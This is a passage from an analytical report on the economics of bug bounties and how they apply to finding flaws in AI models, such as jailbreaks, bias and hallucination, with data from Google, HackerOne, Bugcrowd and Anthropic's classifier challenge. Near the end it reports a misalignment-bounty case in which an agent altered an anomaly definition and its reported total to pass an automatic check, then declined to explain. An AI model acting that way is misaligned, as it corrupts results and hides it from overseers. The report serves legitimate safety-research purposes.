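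New programs drew reports away from existing ones. In the simplest of four statistical comparisons, each program launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program that month. Maillart and colleagues had expected older programs to lose the most reports, but the effect was smaller for them, perhaps because they were already receiving fewer. The typical program got a burst of reports within weeks of opening, followed by a long decline.

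Maillart and colleagues see more benefit in large crowds than Gal-Or and colleagues do. They found that a program with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs. They attribute this to researchers' different skills, since each person finds the bugs that suit their skills and then runs out. Gal-Or and colleagues instead assume equally skilled experts chasing the same bug, in which case newcomers mostly add competition. Both could be right about different programs. The figure of 2.1 may also overstate the benefit of recruiting, because programs with more bugs to find probably attract more researchers.

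### What payment draws effort away from

All these models treat finding bugs as the only useful thing a researcher can do. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers workers who have several useful tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If the employer rewards one task, workers give up more pay whenever they spend time on another. One example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

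Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract is sometimes a fixed wage with no bonus. Their proof assumes that the employer gets nothing of value if the worker neglects the unmeasured task, that time spent on one task is lost to the other, and that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Under these assumptions, a worker on a fixed wage is willing to divide their time between the tasks as the employer asks, but even a small bonus for the measured task would lead the worker to put all their effort into it.

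A tester of AI models can face a similar choice. Suppose someone has 40 hours to spare. They could look for a universal jailbreak, for which a company offers $25,000, or document a chatbot's tendency to sound certain about medical questions that doctors consider open, for which the company pays nothing. The figures in the table are invented.

| Use of the 40 hours | Chance of success | Expected pay | Expected value to the company and its users |
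|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for a universal jailbreak | 2% | $500 | $4,000 |
| Documenting the misleading tendency | Near certain | $0 | $10,000 |

The search pays an average of $12.50 an hour, and 98 times out of 100 it pays nothing. A tester who cares only about money will still choose it over unpaid documentation, even though the documentation is worth $6,000 more to the company and its users.

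Many testers also care about things other than money. Suppose this tester values the satisfaction and professional credit from documenting the tendency at $700. That is more than the $500 the search is worth, so the tester does the documentation. If the company then doubles the prize to $50,000, the search becomes worth $1,000 and the tester switches to it, even though the documentation is the more valuable work.

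One remedy is to pay for the documentation too. A guaranteed fee of just over $500 would persuade even a tester who cares only about money, as long as the prize stayed at $25,000. But it would be hard to decide which documents deserve the fee. A company can count how many forbidden questions a model answered, but it has no comparable way to score an account of a misleading tendency. If it paid for every account, it would attract poor ones.

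Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another remedy, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else. An AI developer could offer a bounty for jailbreaks and pay other people by the hour to document the model's tendencies. This is easier with employees, whom a company can assign to a task, than with outside researchers, who are free to choose the bounty.

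The multitask argument is weaker if one task makes the other easier, because a reward for the measured task can then increase work on both. People who look for jailbreaks learn how a model behaves, and some may write up other problems they notice. But a prize that goes only to the first finder discourages this, because a rival may win it while they are writing up something else.

### How well the models fit AI

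In the bounty models of Gal-Or, Gersbach and Maillart, a bug is discrete, both the finder and the vendor can recognise it, and it disappears once the vendor fixes it. A flaw in an AI model may be a matter of degree, may not look like a flaw to the company, and may come back in the next model.

The finding that higher bounties reduce attackers' success applies least well to AI. If a researcher reports a software bug first, the vendor can usually stop everyone from exploiting it, but an AI developer may only be able to make a reported jailbreak work less often, and attackers may have others. Many people can also use the same jailbreak without the developer noticing, so an attacker doesn't have to be first to succeed. A higher bounty would still bring in more reports, but it would protect people only as far as the developer could act on them.

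This also affects what a developer should pay. In the earlier example, a report of a minor bug saved the vendor $1,000 and the best bounty was $500. If a fix removed only a fifth of the expected harm, the same report would save $200 and the best bounty would be $100. This gives some economic support to the companies' explanation that they exclude most jailbreaks because jailbreaks are hard to fix. But the calculation gives no value to simply knowing about a flaw, which was the reason Brundage, Avin and colleagues gave in 2020 for sometimes paying without a ready fix.

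First-finder rules also cause more trouble when flaws are a matter of degree. Suppose one researcher reports a jailbreak that works 10% of the time, and another then makes it work 60% of the time. The second finding matters more to users, but a company could close it as a duplicate.

All-or-nothing prizes also give researchers more reason to withhold partial findings, because flaws can return in later models. A method that partly works on today's model may win a prize on the next one, unless the researcher reports it now and the developer blocks it.

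Researchers' tendency to move to new programs probably carries over to AI. A new model, like a new program, gives them new flaws to find, so their attention is likely to follow releases. An older model could then have many users but few outsiders still testing it. This is a guess based on security programs, and Maillart and colleagues had no data on AI models.

Researchers should still put in more effort for larger rewards, but Gal-Or and colleagues note that they will expect a smaller reward if the company might wrongly downgrade a severe report. If there is an even chance that the company will reject a valid report, the expected reward is halved, and by the square-root formula researchers will put in 29% less effort. Clear criteria for judging reports can therefore partly substitute for higher rewards.

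AI tools that lower the cost of searching, c, increase effort. In the square-root formula, halving c raises effort as much as doubling the reward. Gal-Or and colleagues argue that if AI lowers costs equally for researchers and attackers, the race between them speeds up but works in much the same way. If it helps attackers more, vendors have to offer more for severe bugs.

The multitask argument applies most directly to AI because it doesn't depend on what counts as a bug. It requires only that some useful work is easier to measure than the rest and competes with it for time. With AI models, the difference in how easily work can be measured can be large. A developer can check in an afternoon whether a jailbreak got answers to ten forbidden questions, but it may need thousands of conversations to establish that a model slightly misleads people about their health. If the developer pays only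 for jailbreaks, only people willing to work unpaid will investigate the misleading health answers.

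## Measured effects of higher rewards in security programs

Records from security bounties show how researchers have responded to higher rewards. The usual measure is the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward. If rewards double and reports rise by 20%, the elasticity is 0.2. In the economic models, doubling the total reward raised effort by 41% or 100%, depending on the formula. Most measured responses are smaller than either, but the response for the most valuable bugs may be much larger.

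### Google triples its top rewards

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty program, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for its most sensitive products went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important ones stayed about the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), who work at Google, used the company's internal records to compare the months before and after. They chose this period because they knew of no large rival that raised its rewards at the same time. The period also came before AI tools for finding bugs were widely used.

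The study covers 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. It includes only bugs that Google's staff confirmed as vulnerabilities, and it counts duplicates once. It therefore measures useful findings, but not how many extra invalid reports the higher rewards brought in.

Researchers found about 35 bugs a month before the change and 48 after it, a rise of 37%. The average payment per bug rose 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. Dividing the percentage rise in bugs by the percentage rise in payment gives an elasticity of about 0.21.

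Comparing two averages can mislead if the number of bugs was already rising. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted one line to the monthly bug counts before July 2024 and another to the counts after it. A gap between the lines in July would suggest a sudden effect, and a steeper second line would suggest a gradual one. They estimated a gap of 13 bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about −3 to 29, so the data are compatible with no jump. The slope estimate was similarly uncertain. A sudden jump was not very likely because a bug can take months to find, and six months of later data are too few to measure a gradual rise well.

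Two other Google programs, for abuse of its products and for open-source software, kept roughly the same price lists throughout. The number of bugs in these programs rose by 11%, which suggests that some of the 37% rise would have happened anyway. The comparison is rough because the programs cover different software and had only 367 bugs between them. Their average payment rose by 76% without a new price list, so the average evidently depends a good deal on which bugs people report.

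Other events in the same six months make the total harder to interpret. In October 2024, Google moved its cloud products into a separate program with similar rewards, and the announcement alone may have attracted researchers. When Wang and colleagues removed the cloud bugs, which made up about 40% of the earlier total, the overall increase disappeared. The higher rewards may have had little effect on the total, or the result could reflect a large grant that Google offered to a few top researchers in December, which drew them away from their usual bug hunting. It is therefore plausible but unproven that higher rewards brought in more bugs overall.

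### More bugs in the most sensitive products

The evidence is stronger for valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues used three overlapping definitions of a valuable bug, based on the importance of the product (Tier 0 is the highest), the severity of the vulnerability, and whether reviewers had marked the report as exceptionally good.

| Bugs counted | Extra bugs per month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
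| All | About 13 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| In Tier 0 products | About 3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High or critical severity | About 6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| Exceptionally good reports | About 4 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |

The high elasticity for Tier 0 is based on few bugs. The monthly rates imply about six in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after. Google also changed the product groups in its price list that July, so part of the increase could come from how staff labelled the bugs. Still, the rise in Tier 0 bugs passed the stricter tests that the total failed, and it remained when Wang and colleagues excluded cloud bugs.

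Higher rewards seem to have led researchers to look at more important products and write better reports, but there is only weak evidence that they found more severe vulnerabilities. The elasticity for severe bugs was close to that for all bugs, and the share of low-severity bugs also rose.

Some of this effort probably came from elsewhere in the program. The share of bugs in Google's ordinary products fell by about half, which implies that their number fell from roughly ten a month to seven, although rewards for those products had also risen. The theory of workers with several tasks predicts this kind of shift when one task starts to pay much better than another.

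Wang and colleagues also separated veterans, who had reported to the program before July 2024, from newcomers. Veterans found fewer bugs overall than before, as usually happens when people leave or run out of ideas, but they accounted for much of the increase in valuable ones. The number of newcomers did not rise noticeably, but a few who arrived after the change were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to higher rewards, while people who come across a bug in a product they use need only enough money to make a report worth writing.

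This explanation fits the data, but it leaves open whether the productive newcomers had been idle or working for other companies. If they had come from other companies' programs, those companies would have lost some of the work Google gained, and companies would get a smaller response than Google did if they all raised their rewards together.

The total number of bugs kept growing in 2025, but Tier 0 bugs and exceptionally good reports tapered off later in the year. Researchers may have already found the easier bugs. By then other companies had raised their rewards and AI tools had spread, so the later figures are not a reliable measure of the effect of the 2024 increase. They also come from the start of the surge in AI-written reports that Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes.

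### A small response across HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated the elasticity across many companies. They used more than 3,800 monthly records of individual HackerOne programs' results, from August 2014 to January 2020. Ng worked for HackerOne, which has an interest in showing that small companies can benefit from bounties.

One study found that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median program, which received four valid reports a month. The estimates imply that doubling the average bounty was associated with about one extra valid report every two months. The study concludes that money is not the main motive for most security researchers, and that companies with small budgets can still get useful reports. The size and fame of the company also made almost no difference. A company in the top quarter by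 revenue could expect about 0.05 more valid reports a month than one in the bottom quarter.

Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that their estimate of the elasticity is probably too low, because they had no data on severity. A month in which researchers report one severe bug can have a high average bounty and few reports, which makes high bounties look ineffective. Their model also left over 60% of the variation in reports unexplained, even after allowing for lasting differences between programs.

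Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* found a similarly weak link in a simpler comparison of public programs. Differences in average bounty accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the number of reports the programs received. This is weak evidence about cause, since a company that receives few reports may raise its bounties to attract more.

These low figures are compatible with the large response at the top of Google's program. Google's elasticity for all bugs together is 0.21, close to the HackerOne estimate. Tier 0 bugs made up only about 1% of Google's total before the change, so a tenfold increase in them added less than 9% to the total and would have little effect on an average across all bugs.

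The studies also made different comparisons. Google's researchers saw one company triple its top price while other companies' prices stayed the same, and they could move to the better-paid products without learning a new program's rules. Sridhar and Ng mostly compared ordinary differences in what companies had paid, which may have been too small to change anyone's plans. The median bounty was about $367. The response was about as small when they compared each program only with itself over time, so the difference between studying one program and many is a less convincing explanation for the studies' different results than the difference between average and top-tier bugs.

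HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that new researchers cared least about the size of the reward and that the best researchers cared more, because they had other opportunities. Sridhar and Ng did not test this impression, but it agrees with what Google later saw.

### A few people earn much of the money

*Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) covers more than 480,000 submissions to Bugcrowd from 2012 to mid-2021. The 100 most successful users submitted 23% of all reports and earned 44% of the rewards. Only 17.5% of the people who submitted anything were ever paid. On HackerOne, Walshe and Simpson found that the top 100 users accounted for more than half of some 72,000 vulnerability reports.

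Maillart and colleagues found the same pattern within single programs on HackerOne. For every 43 researchers who found more than a given number of bugs, about one found more than ten times that number.

Skill is probably not the only reason some researchers earn more than others. Companies invite successful researchers to private programs, where less competition helps them earn even more. Private programs on Bugcrowd received a larger share of new, valid findings than public ones. When 86 private programs opened to everyone, the number of reports surged and then fell, but it stayed higher than in programs that remained private.

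A sudden increase in the number of researchers can have little effect on the number of new findings. In *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022) studied Bugcrowd during the Covid-19 pandemic, which left many people with more free time. They compared March to May 2020 with the same months in other years. The number of active researchers rose by 72% from 2019, and valid reports rose by 172%, from 9,525 to 25,864.

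Most of the extra valid reports were duplicates. The share of valid reports that earned money fell from 36% to 16%, so the number of paid reports rose by only about a fifth. The average payment for a valid report, including those that earned nothing, dropped by 66% to $122. In public programs, where most newcomers had to start, only 7% of valid reports earned anything.

The pandemic brought these people in, so the figures help to separate the effect of having more researchers from the effect of paying them more. However, the newcomers were inexperienced, and the number of programs grew much less than the number of reports. Zrahia and colleagues calculated that paid reports would have more than doubled if enough new programs had appeared to keep the chance of payment at its usual level. Most of the newcomers didn't stay, and the group submitted 89% fewer reports in the same months of 2021.

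### Fewer findings as programs age

In the 35 HackerOne programs that Maillart and colleagues studied, the rate of bug discovery after the opening burst typically fell by about a quarter each time a program doubled in age. At that pace, a ten-month-old program would receive about 40% as many bugs a month as it did at one month. Exceptions included Twitter's program, where the rate was almost constant, and that of VKontakte, a Russian social network, where it peaked months after the program opened.

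Sridhar and Ng also found a decline. Programs in the oldest quarter received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those in the youngest quarter, a large difference when the median was four. But Walshe and Simpson described the rate as fairly constant after the first rush. They looked at graphs of six programs, where a decline that slows with age could easily look flat.

The studies disagree about whether new programs take reports from old ones. Maillart and colleagues found that they did, but Sridhar and Ng pointed out that companies might start programs when existing ones were doing well, which would distort the comparison. Sridhar and Ng tried to correct for this by using news of data breaches, which might lead a company to start a program regardless of how other programs were doing. They found no statistically significant effect, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a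 moderate one.

### What a finding costs compared with salaried staff

Using HackerOne data collected around the start of 2019, Walshe and Simpson estimated that an average bounty program paid $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, for 156 valid reports, 13 of them critical. That is about $540 a report. For comparison, they estimated that hiring another software engineer in London would cost $65,133 in the first year, including recruitment.

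At those prices, an engineer would have to find about 120 valid bugs a year to match the bounty. Walshe and Simpson had no data on how many an engineer would find and warned that this limits the comparison. An engineer can also prevent bugs by writing better code, which a bounty hunter cannot do.

The $540 estimate is too low because, as Sridhar and Ng noted, it excludes platform fees, management and the work of sifting through reports. The engineer's figure is also too low because it covers only salary and recruitment. Spending varied widely around the average, with Oath, an internet company, spending nearly $1 million a year. An earlier study of browser bounties by Finifter and colleagues, as Walshe and Simpson report it, implies a cost of roughly $1,100 per vulnerability for Chrome and $3,800 for Firefox.

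The average payment per bug can understate the cost of getting more bugs reported. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that Google's monthly payments rose by about $148,000 for 13 extra bugs, or more than $11,000 for each extra bug. The new average payment was only $4,175, but Google also paid more for bugs that researchers would have reported at the old rates. Counting only the three extra Tier 0 bugs a month, each cost nearly $50,000. That could still be a bargain if one of them would have allowed a serious attack, but nobody knows how many Google's own staff would have found, which Wang and colleagues call a major open question.

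### What to expect when the target is an AI model

Higher rewards should bring more serious findings about AI models if a company can tell researchers in advance which findings it considers serious. Google did this by listing its most important products. An AI developer can do something similar for agents that read private email, or for a fixed set of questions about biology. A price list for misleading advice is much harder to write. The response to higher rewards also depends on skilled people having spare time or being willing to leave other programs. If several AI developers raised their rewards at once, each should expect a smaller response than Google got.

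A small group should find most of the serious flaws if the necessary skills are scarce. This seems likely for flaws in the software around a model, where the work resembles ordinary security research. It is less certain for jailbreaks, since people can try them in plain language without knowing how to program. A bounty for ordinary jailbreaks might pay more people, but also attract duplicate reports like those Bugcrowd saw in 2020.

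Easy findings should run out if fixes remove flaws permanently and the product changes slowly enough for researchers to find the remaining ones. This condition is the most doubtful for AI models, whose flaws may survive a fix or return in a later model. Researchers could then keep finding easy flaws for as long as the developer releases new models.

In 2025 Google added AI products to its abuse program, and those products accounted for most of the program's increase in exceptionally good reports that year. New targets thus seem to have attracted good work without a general rise in the program's rewards. But these reports covered new products over a few months, so they can't show whether researchers would eventually run out of problems to find in one model.

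### The flaws that nobody reported

All these studies count reports, and a flaw is counted only if someone finds it and decides to submit it. A drop in reports can mean that a product has become safer, that the remaining flaws are harder to find, or that researchers have lost interest. Even a large response to higher rewards, such as the one Google saw in Tier 0, doesn't show how many similar bugs remain.

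Financial companies in Sridhar and Ng's data received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies outside the industries that Sridhar and Ng singled out. The financial companies may have had better security, but a former security chief at Facebook suggested to Sridhar and Ng that some researchers might keep quiet about flaws that criminals could easily turn into money. A low number of reports could therefore mean that a company is either safer or less safe.

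In a HackerOne survey that Sridhar and Ng cite, nearly a quarter of 1,698 top researchers said they had at some point not reported a vulnerability because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal liability. Those flaws are missing from the bounty data, and higher rewards without legal protection would not have led the researchers to report them.

Gersbach and colleagues proposed planting flaws to attract more searchers. A company could also use planted flaws to learn something about what researchers miss. If researchers reported eight out of ten planted flaws, they probably also found most of the real flaws that were equally easy to find. The company would learn little about kinds of flaw it had not thought to plant.

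## Surveys of what AI companies leave out of scope

Researchers have little reason to report a flaw that a company's rules exclude, so those rules affect which flaws appear in bounty records. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the rules of 264 AI companies. Most had no written position on AI flaws. The rest usually accepted reports of attacks on data and accounts, but often excluded jailbreaks and false answers.

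### How 264 companies take reports

Piao and colleagues chose the companies from product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market-research firm, and merged the entries so that each company appeared once. The sample includes developers of large models and makers of coding assistants and data-science platforms, but not firms that only put a chatbot on their website. The results may not apply to small companies that build on other firms' models. These companies seem even less likely to have rules about AI flaws.

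To find each company's policy, the team searched bounty platforms, the web, and security.txt files, which websites use to tell people where to report vulnerabilities. They found no public reporting channel, not even an email address, for 96 companies (36%). They may have missed a few channels, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too. About 40% of the companies ran a bounty program, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address.

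Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws or AI products in their policies. Among companies that develop models, 48% did. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text from the 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check consistency, two of the researchers coded the same 100 passages separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

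### Which AI flaws the policies accept

The policies named kinds of AI flaw 140 times, 94 times as in scope and 46 times as out of scope. The table gives the counts for seven of the 18 categories.

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
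| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Harmful output, jailbreaks and hallucination together account for 26 of the 46 exclusions. The counts are small, so a few companies could change the totals substantially by rewriting their policies. The harmful-output category also includes insecure output, so some of its ten acceptances may concern ordinary software problems, such as a program that runs code from a model without checking it.

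Companies were most consistent about flaws they defined by their result. If an attacker can read another customer's files, it matters little to the company whether the attack used a database query or a prompt. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies accept reports of model extraction because it threatens their own intellectual property.

Only 33 bounty programs published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Of these, 20 used the same reward scale for AI and conventional flaws, four paid less for AI flaws, and nine paid more for them than for most conventional flaws of similar severity. No program's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a conventional one. Once a company accepts a kind of AI flaw, it seldom pays less for it than for a conventional flaw, so the larger obstacle is getting the flaw accepted.

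### Why practice can differ from policy

A company may accept reports of flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no rule about AI flaws but fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. Piao and colleagues put Cursor among 115 companies whose policies were "silent" on AI flaws. Of these, 49 ran their programs on platforms that had added categories for AI flaws to their report forms. Researchers could therefore report an AI flaw to these companies but could not tell in advance whether the company would consider it.

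Policy texts also don't describe flaws that a company's own staff find. Outsiders can't read the terms of private bounty programs, and the study identified ten of these. Listing a type of flaw as in scope doesn't show that the company has ever paid for a report of one or fixed one.

The policies also change quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. They listed OpenAI among the companies that accepted AI reports only through a separate, unpaid channel, but OpenAI has since opened its paid safety program.

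### Policies compared with public incidents

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents, recorded up to December 2024, that involved companies in their sample. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures that draws heavily on the news. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for 15%. Both categories are content safety problems, and only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. Together they make up 41% of the incidents, although Piao and colleagues state that most public incidents concern content safety.

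Like the policies, academic security research focused on technical problems. More than half of the AI papers that Piao and colleagues examined from four leading security conferences dealt with attacks on models, such as corrupting their training data or copying them. The choice of conferences may partly explain this, since studies of discrimination often appear elsewhere.

The incident data have the opposite bias. Journalists are likely to notice a chatbot that insults someone, but may never hear about a security flaw that a company quietly fixed. The mismatch between policies and incidents is probably real, but these samples exaggerate it by an unknown amount.

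An incident can also happen without any flaw that a bounty could have caught. If someone uses an image generator to make a misleading political picture, the product may be working as its developer intended. The company would have learned little if a bounty hunter had made the same picture first.

### Tendencies and dangerous capabilities

None of the study's named categories covers flattery or deception, although its seven "other" entries may include a few such cases. These tendencies don't suit payment per finding because they are patterns across many conversations, so a single flattering answer proves little. A developer needs to know how often the model flatters people, on which subjects, and whether the flattery changes what people do.

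At least one program has paid for examples of such behaviour. In August and September 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, offered rewards for cases in which AI agents pursued unintended or unsafe goals. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025), in *Misalignment Bounty*, report that it received 295 submissions and paid for nine. The awards ranged from $250 to $1,000 and totalled $3,750.

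In one winning entry, an agent had to audit a company's transactions and pass an automatic check. It failed at first because it had flagged too few anomalies. The agent then loosened the definition of an anomaly and changed the total in its report. It also found and fixed a real error in the audit software. When asked afterward how it had done the task, the agent declined to answer.

Palisade wanted examples that would raise public awareness, and "viral potential" was one of its eight criteria. It also asked for new kinds of misbehaviour, so a careful measurement of a known kind would have scored poorly. Entrants could revise their scenarios until an agent misbehaved, and Palisade did not test variations. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from finding unprompted misbehaviour in ordinary use. The winning entries show that an agent can behave in these ways, but they don't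 measure how often it does.

A model may have a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, even if its safeguards usually block it. The biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic test those safeguards. A successful jailbreak shows that the model answered a set of forbidden questions, but not how much its answers would help a person without training. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people working with and without the model, and few outsiders could afford such a study in the hope of a reward.

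Companies may also decide that a capability with legitimate uses doesn't need fixing. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which applied before its October 2025 AI program, excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as finding a vulnerability in open-source software. This kept Google from paying for reports of things attackers could already do, but the rules made no exception for uses that a model might make cheaper or faster.

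### Bias and slow harms

Evidence of bias usually requires many tests. Suppose a hiring model recommends 50% of men and 45% of equally qualified women. A tester would need about 1,600 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A jailbreak hunter can stop after one success, but someone looking for this bias has to run all the tests and may still find nothing.

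Some harms also develop too slowly for a short test to reveal. If a chatbot makes people slightly more dependent on it each week, no single answer shows the harm. Other harms are spread across so many people that no one person has much reason to complain. Brundage and colleagues recognised part of this problem in 2020, when they argued that people should be able to report issues that existing safety metrics capture poorly.

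A few organisations have paid for reports of bias. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found five programs in a November 2024 search, all based on short contests. The published prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. The organisers were Twitter, two nonprofits, the US Department of Defense and Bugcrowd, which offered private contests to its clients. Twitter was the only company that invited the public to test its own product for bias.

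Twitter also took little risk, because it had already moved away from its image-cropping algorithm. A company might be much less willing to invite the same scrutiny of a product it still sells.

Paying for reports of bias can still miss harms to some groups. Twitter's bias bounty gave more points for harms that affected more people. According to Kucenko and colleagues, Kenway and colleagues objected that this discouraged people from looking for harms to smaller groups, such as transgender people.

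Standing programs also seem to have begun covering bias. Piao and colleagues found that the travel company Skyscanner gave researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias, and that the policy changes of 2024 included new bounty prices for bias. They don't report how much anyone has earned from these offers.

### Searches that find nothing

A bounty doesn't pay for an unsuccessful search, even a careful one from which the company could learn something about its product. Suppose ten testers each spend 40 hours looking for a certain kind of flaw, and that if such a flaw existed, a tester would have a 1% chance of finding it in each hour of work. The chance that they would all miss it is 0.99 to the power of 400, or about 2%. Finding nothing would therefore be strong evidence that the flaw was absent.

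This calculation assumes that the testers don't all try the same things and that the company knows how likely they are to succeed. In practice, the company doesn't know either of these things, and it usually doesn't know how many hours the testers worked.

The company could pay testers for good logs, but it would then have to check that they had done the work, and it would in effect be paying for their time.

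### Flaws that several developers share

Some flaws affect models from several developers, but each developer's bounty covers only its own products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and accepted reports only about the company's own systems. The other eight, which included public databases and cybersecurity agencies, accepted reports about any developer's systems.

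Of the 12 systems, some accepted only security vulnerabilities, and others only incidents that had already happened. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields and sorted flaws into different categories, so a researcher could not simply copy a report from one form to another. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports.

Even a single developer's scope can be hard to interpret. SecurityWeek reported that Google's AI program excluded prompt injections, but Longpre and colleagues found that the program accepted three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defined.

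Organisations that receive a report don't normally pass it on to everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when their models could have the same flaw. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five developers' models may therefore have to fill in five forms, and earns nothing if all five exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. Each developer also has little reason to pay for the benefit to the other four.

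In conventional security, many vulnerabilities receive a CVE identifier, a reference number in a public catalogue that helps spread warnings among security teams. OpenAI's CVE policy (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content policies. OpenAI encourages people to report these through other channels, but other developers won't learn about them from its CVE records.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to let researchers send one report to many organisations. Researchers first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine the remaining questions, and only six fields are mandatory. They can then download the report or send it to selected developers, agencies and databases. If the report involves child sexual abuse material, the system blocks it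 and refers the researcher to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some security researchers tried early versions of the system by reporting real flaws they had found before. The team has not yet measured whether the system brings in more reports or leads to faster fixes. It should save researchers time, but it does not pay them or change which flaws earn a bounty. Every recipient also has to review the report, and wider circulation makes details of an unfixed flaw more likely to leak.

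### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven described the behaviour as expected. Five cited poor reproducibility, and four cited low risk. Only two said they could not patch the flaw, although this is the reason OpenAI gave when it first excluded model safety issues.

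One of Google's two reasons for excluding jailbreaks was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is a good reason to exclude a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear at the person who asked it to, but a poor one when the answer could help that person harm others, as some answers about biology could.

The own-session argument also assumes that the user is the attacker, but the user is the victim when a chatbot flatters them into bad decisions or gives them false medical advice. Each case may affect only one session, but the same behaviour can occur in millions.

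Google's other reason was that a complete fix "may be completely infeasible". This is persuasive when a company already knows about a weakness and another example wouldn't help reduce it. But a partial fix can still prevent harm, and companies often accept reports of flaws they can't fully fix. Prompt injection is also hard to eliminate, yet the policies included it ten times and excluded it four times. They included jailbreaks three times and excluded them eight times. That difference can't be due to how hard the flaws are to fix, but it could be because prompt injection often harms someone other than the attacker.

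OpenAI's original rules support the same conclusion. TechTarget reported that they excluded problems with the content of a model's answers unless these had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. Such an impact gives the company a stronger reason to try to fix the model's behaviour, though it doesn't make the behaviour any easier to fix.

A company can also reasonably call a behaviour expected, since every language model makes some mistakes. But users can't tell from this how many mistakes to expect. If a model is wrong about one medicine far more often than about others, a report of that pattern is useful even though everyone knows that models hallucinate. Similarly, a company can deal with poor reproducibility by asking for a success rate, as OpenAI does for attacks on agents.

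Another argument is that paying for every jailbreak would overwhelm reviewers. This is not among the reasons Piao and colleagues counted, but the flood of duplicate reports at Bugcrowd in 2020 suggests that it is a serious one.

Palisade's bounty suggests one way to handle submissions. Entrants had to submit each scenario in a standard package that Palisade could run automatically. Palisade ran every scenario with the same kind of agent, used a language model to pick out the promising results, and then had people review them. This worked for 295 submissions and small prizes. It might not work for many thousands of submissions, or for prizes large enough to make fooling the language model worthwhile.

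Companies can also limit the number of reports by inviting only selected researchers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for biology. This suits the search for jailbreaks when it requires expert knowledge. It suits the search for bias less well, because the first people to notice that a model treats a group badly may be ordinary users in that group.

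## Results of developers' own jailbreak challenges

Anthropic has published detailed results for several of its jailbreak bounties, including how long participants worked and how many forbidden questions they got answered. These bounties all tested Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for screening a model's conversations. The results from 2024 and early 2025 apply to versions that Anthropic has since replaced.

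### The first test, in 2024

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne. About 800 people applied. An earlier Claude model scored most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

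Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten, and less for one that worked on fewer. Participants sent in 113 reports, of which Sharma and colleagues counted 85 after removing invalid, off-topic and superseded ones. No reported jailbreak worked on all ten questions, but Anthropic still paid $95,000, nearly all of it in partial awards.

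Anthropic's headline figure of over 3,000 hours of testing is conservative. The best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. They acknowledge that participants may have overstated their hours.

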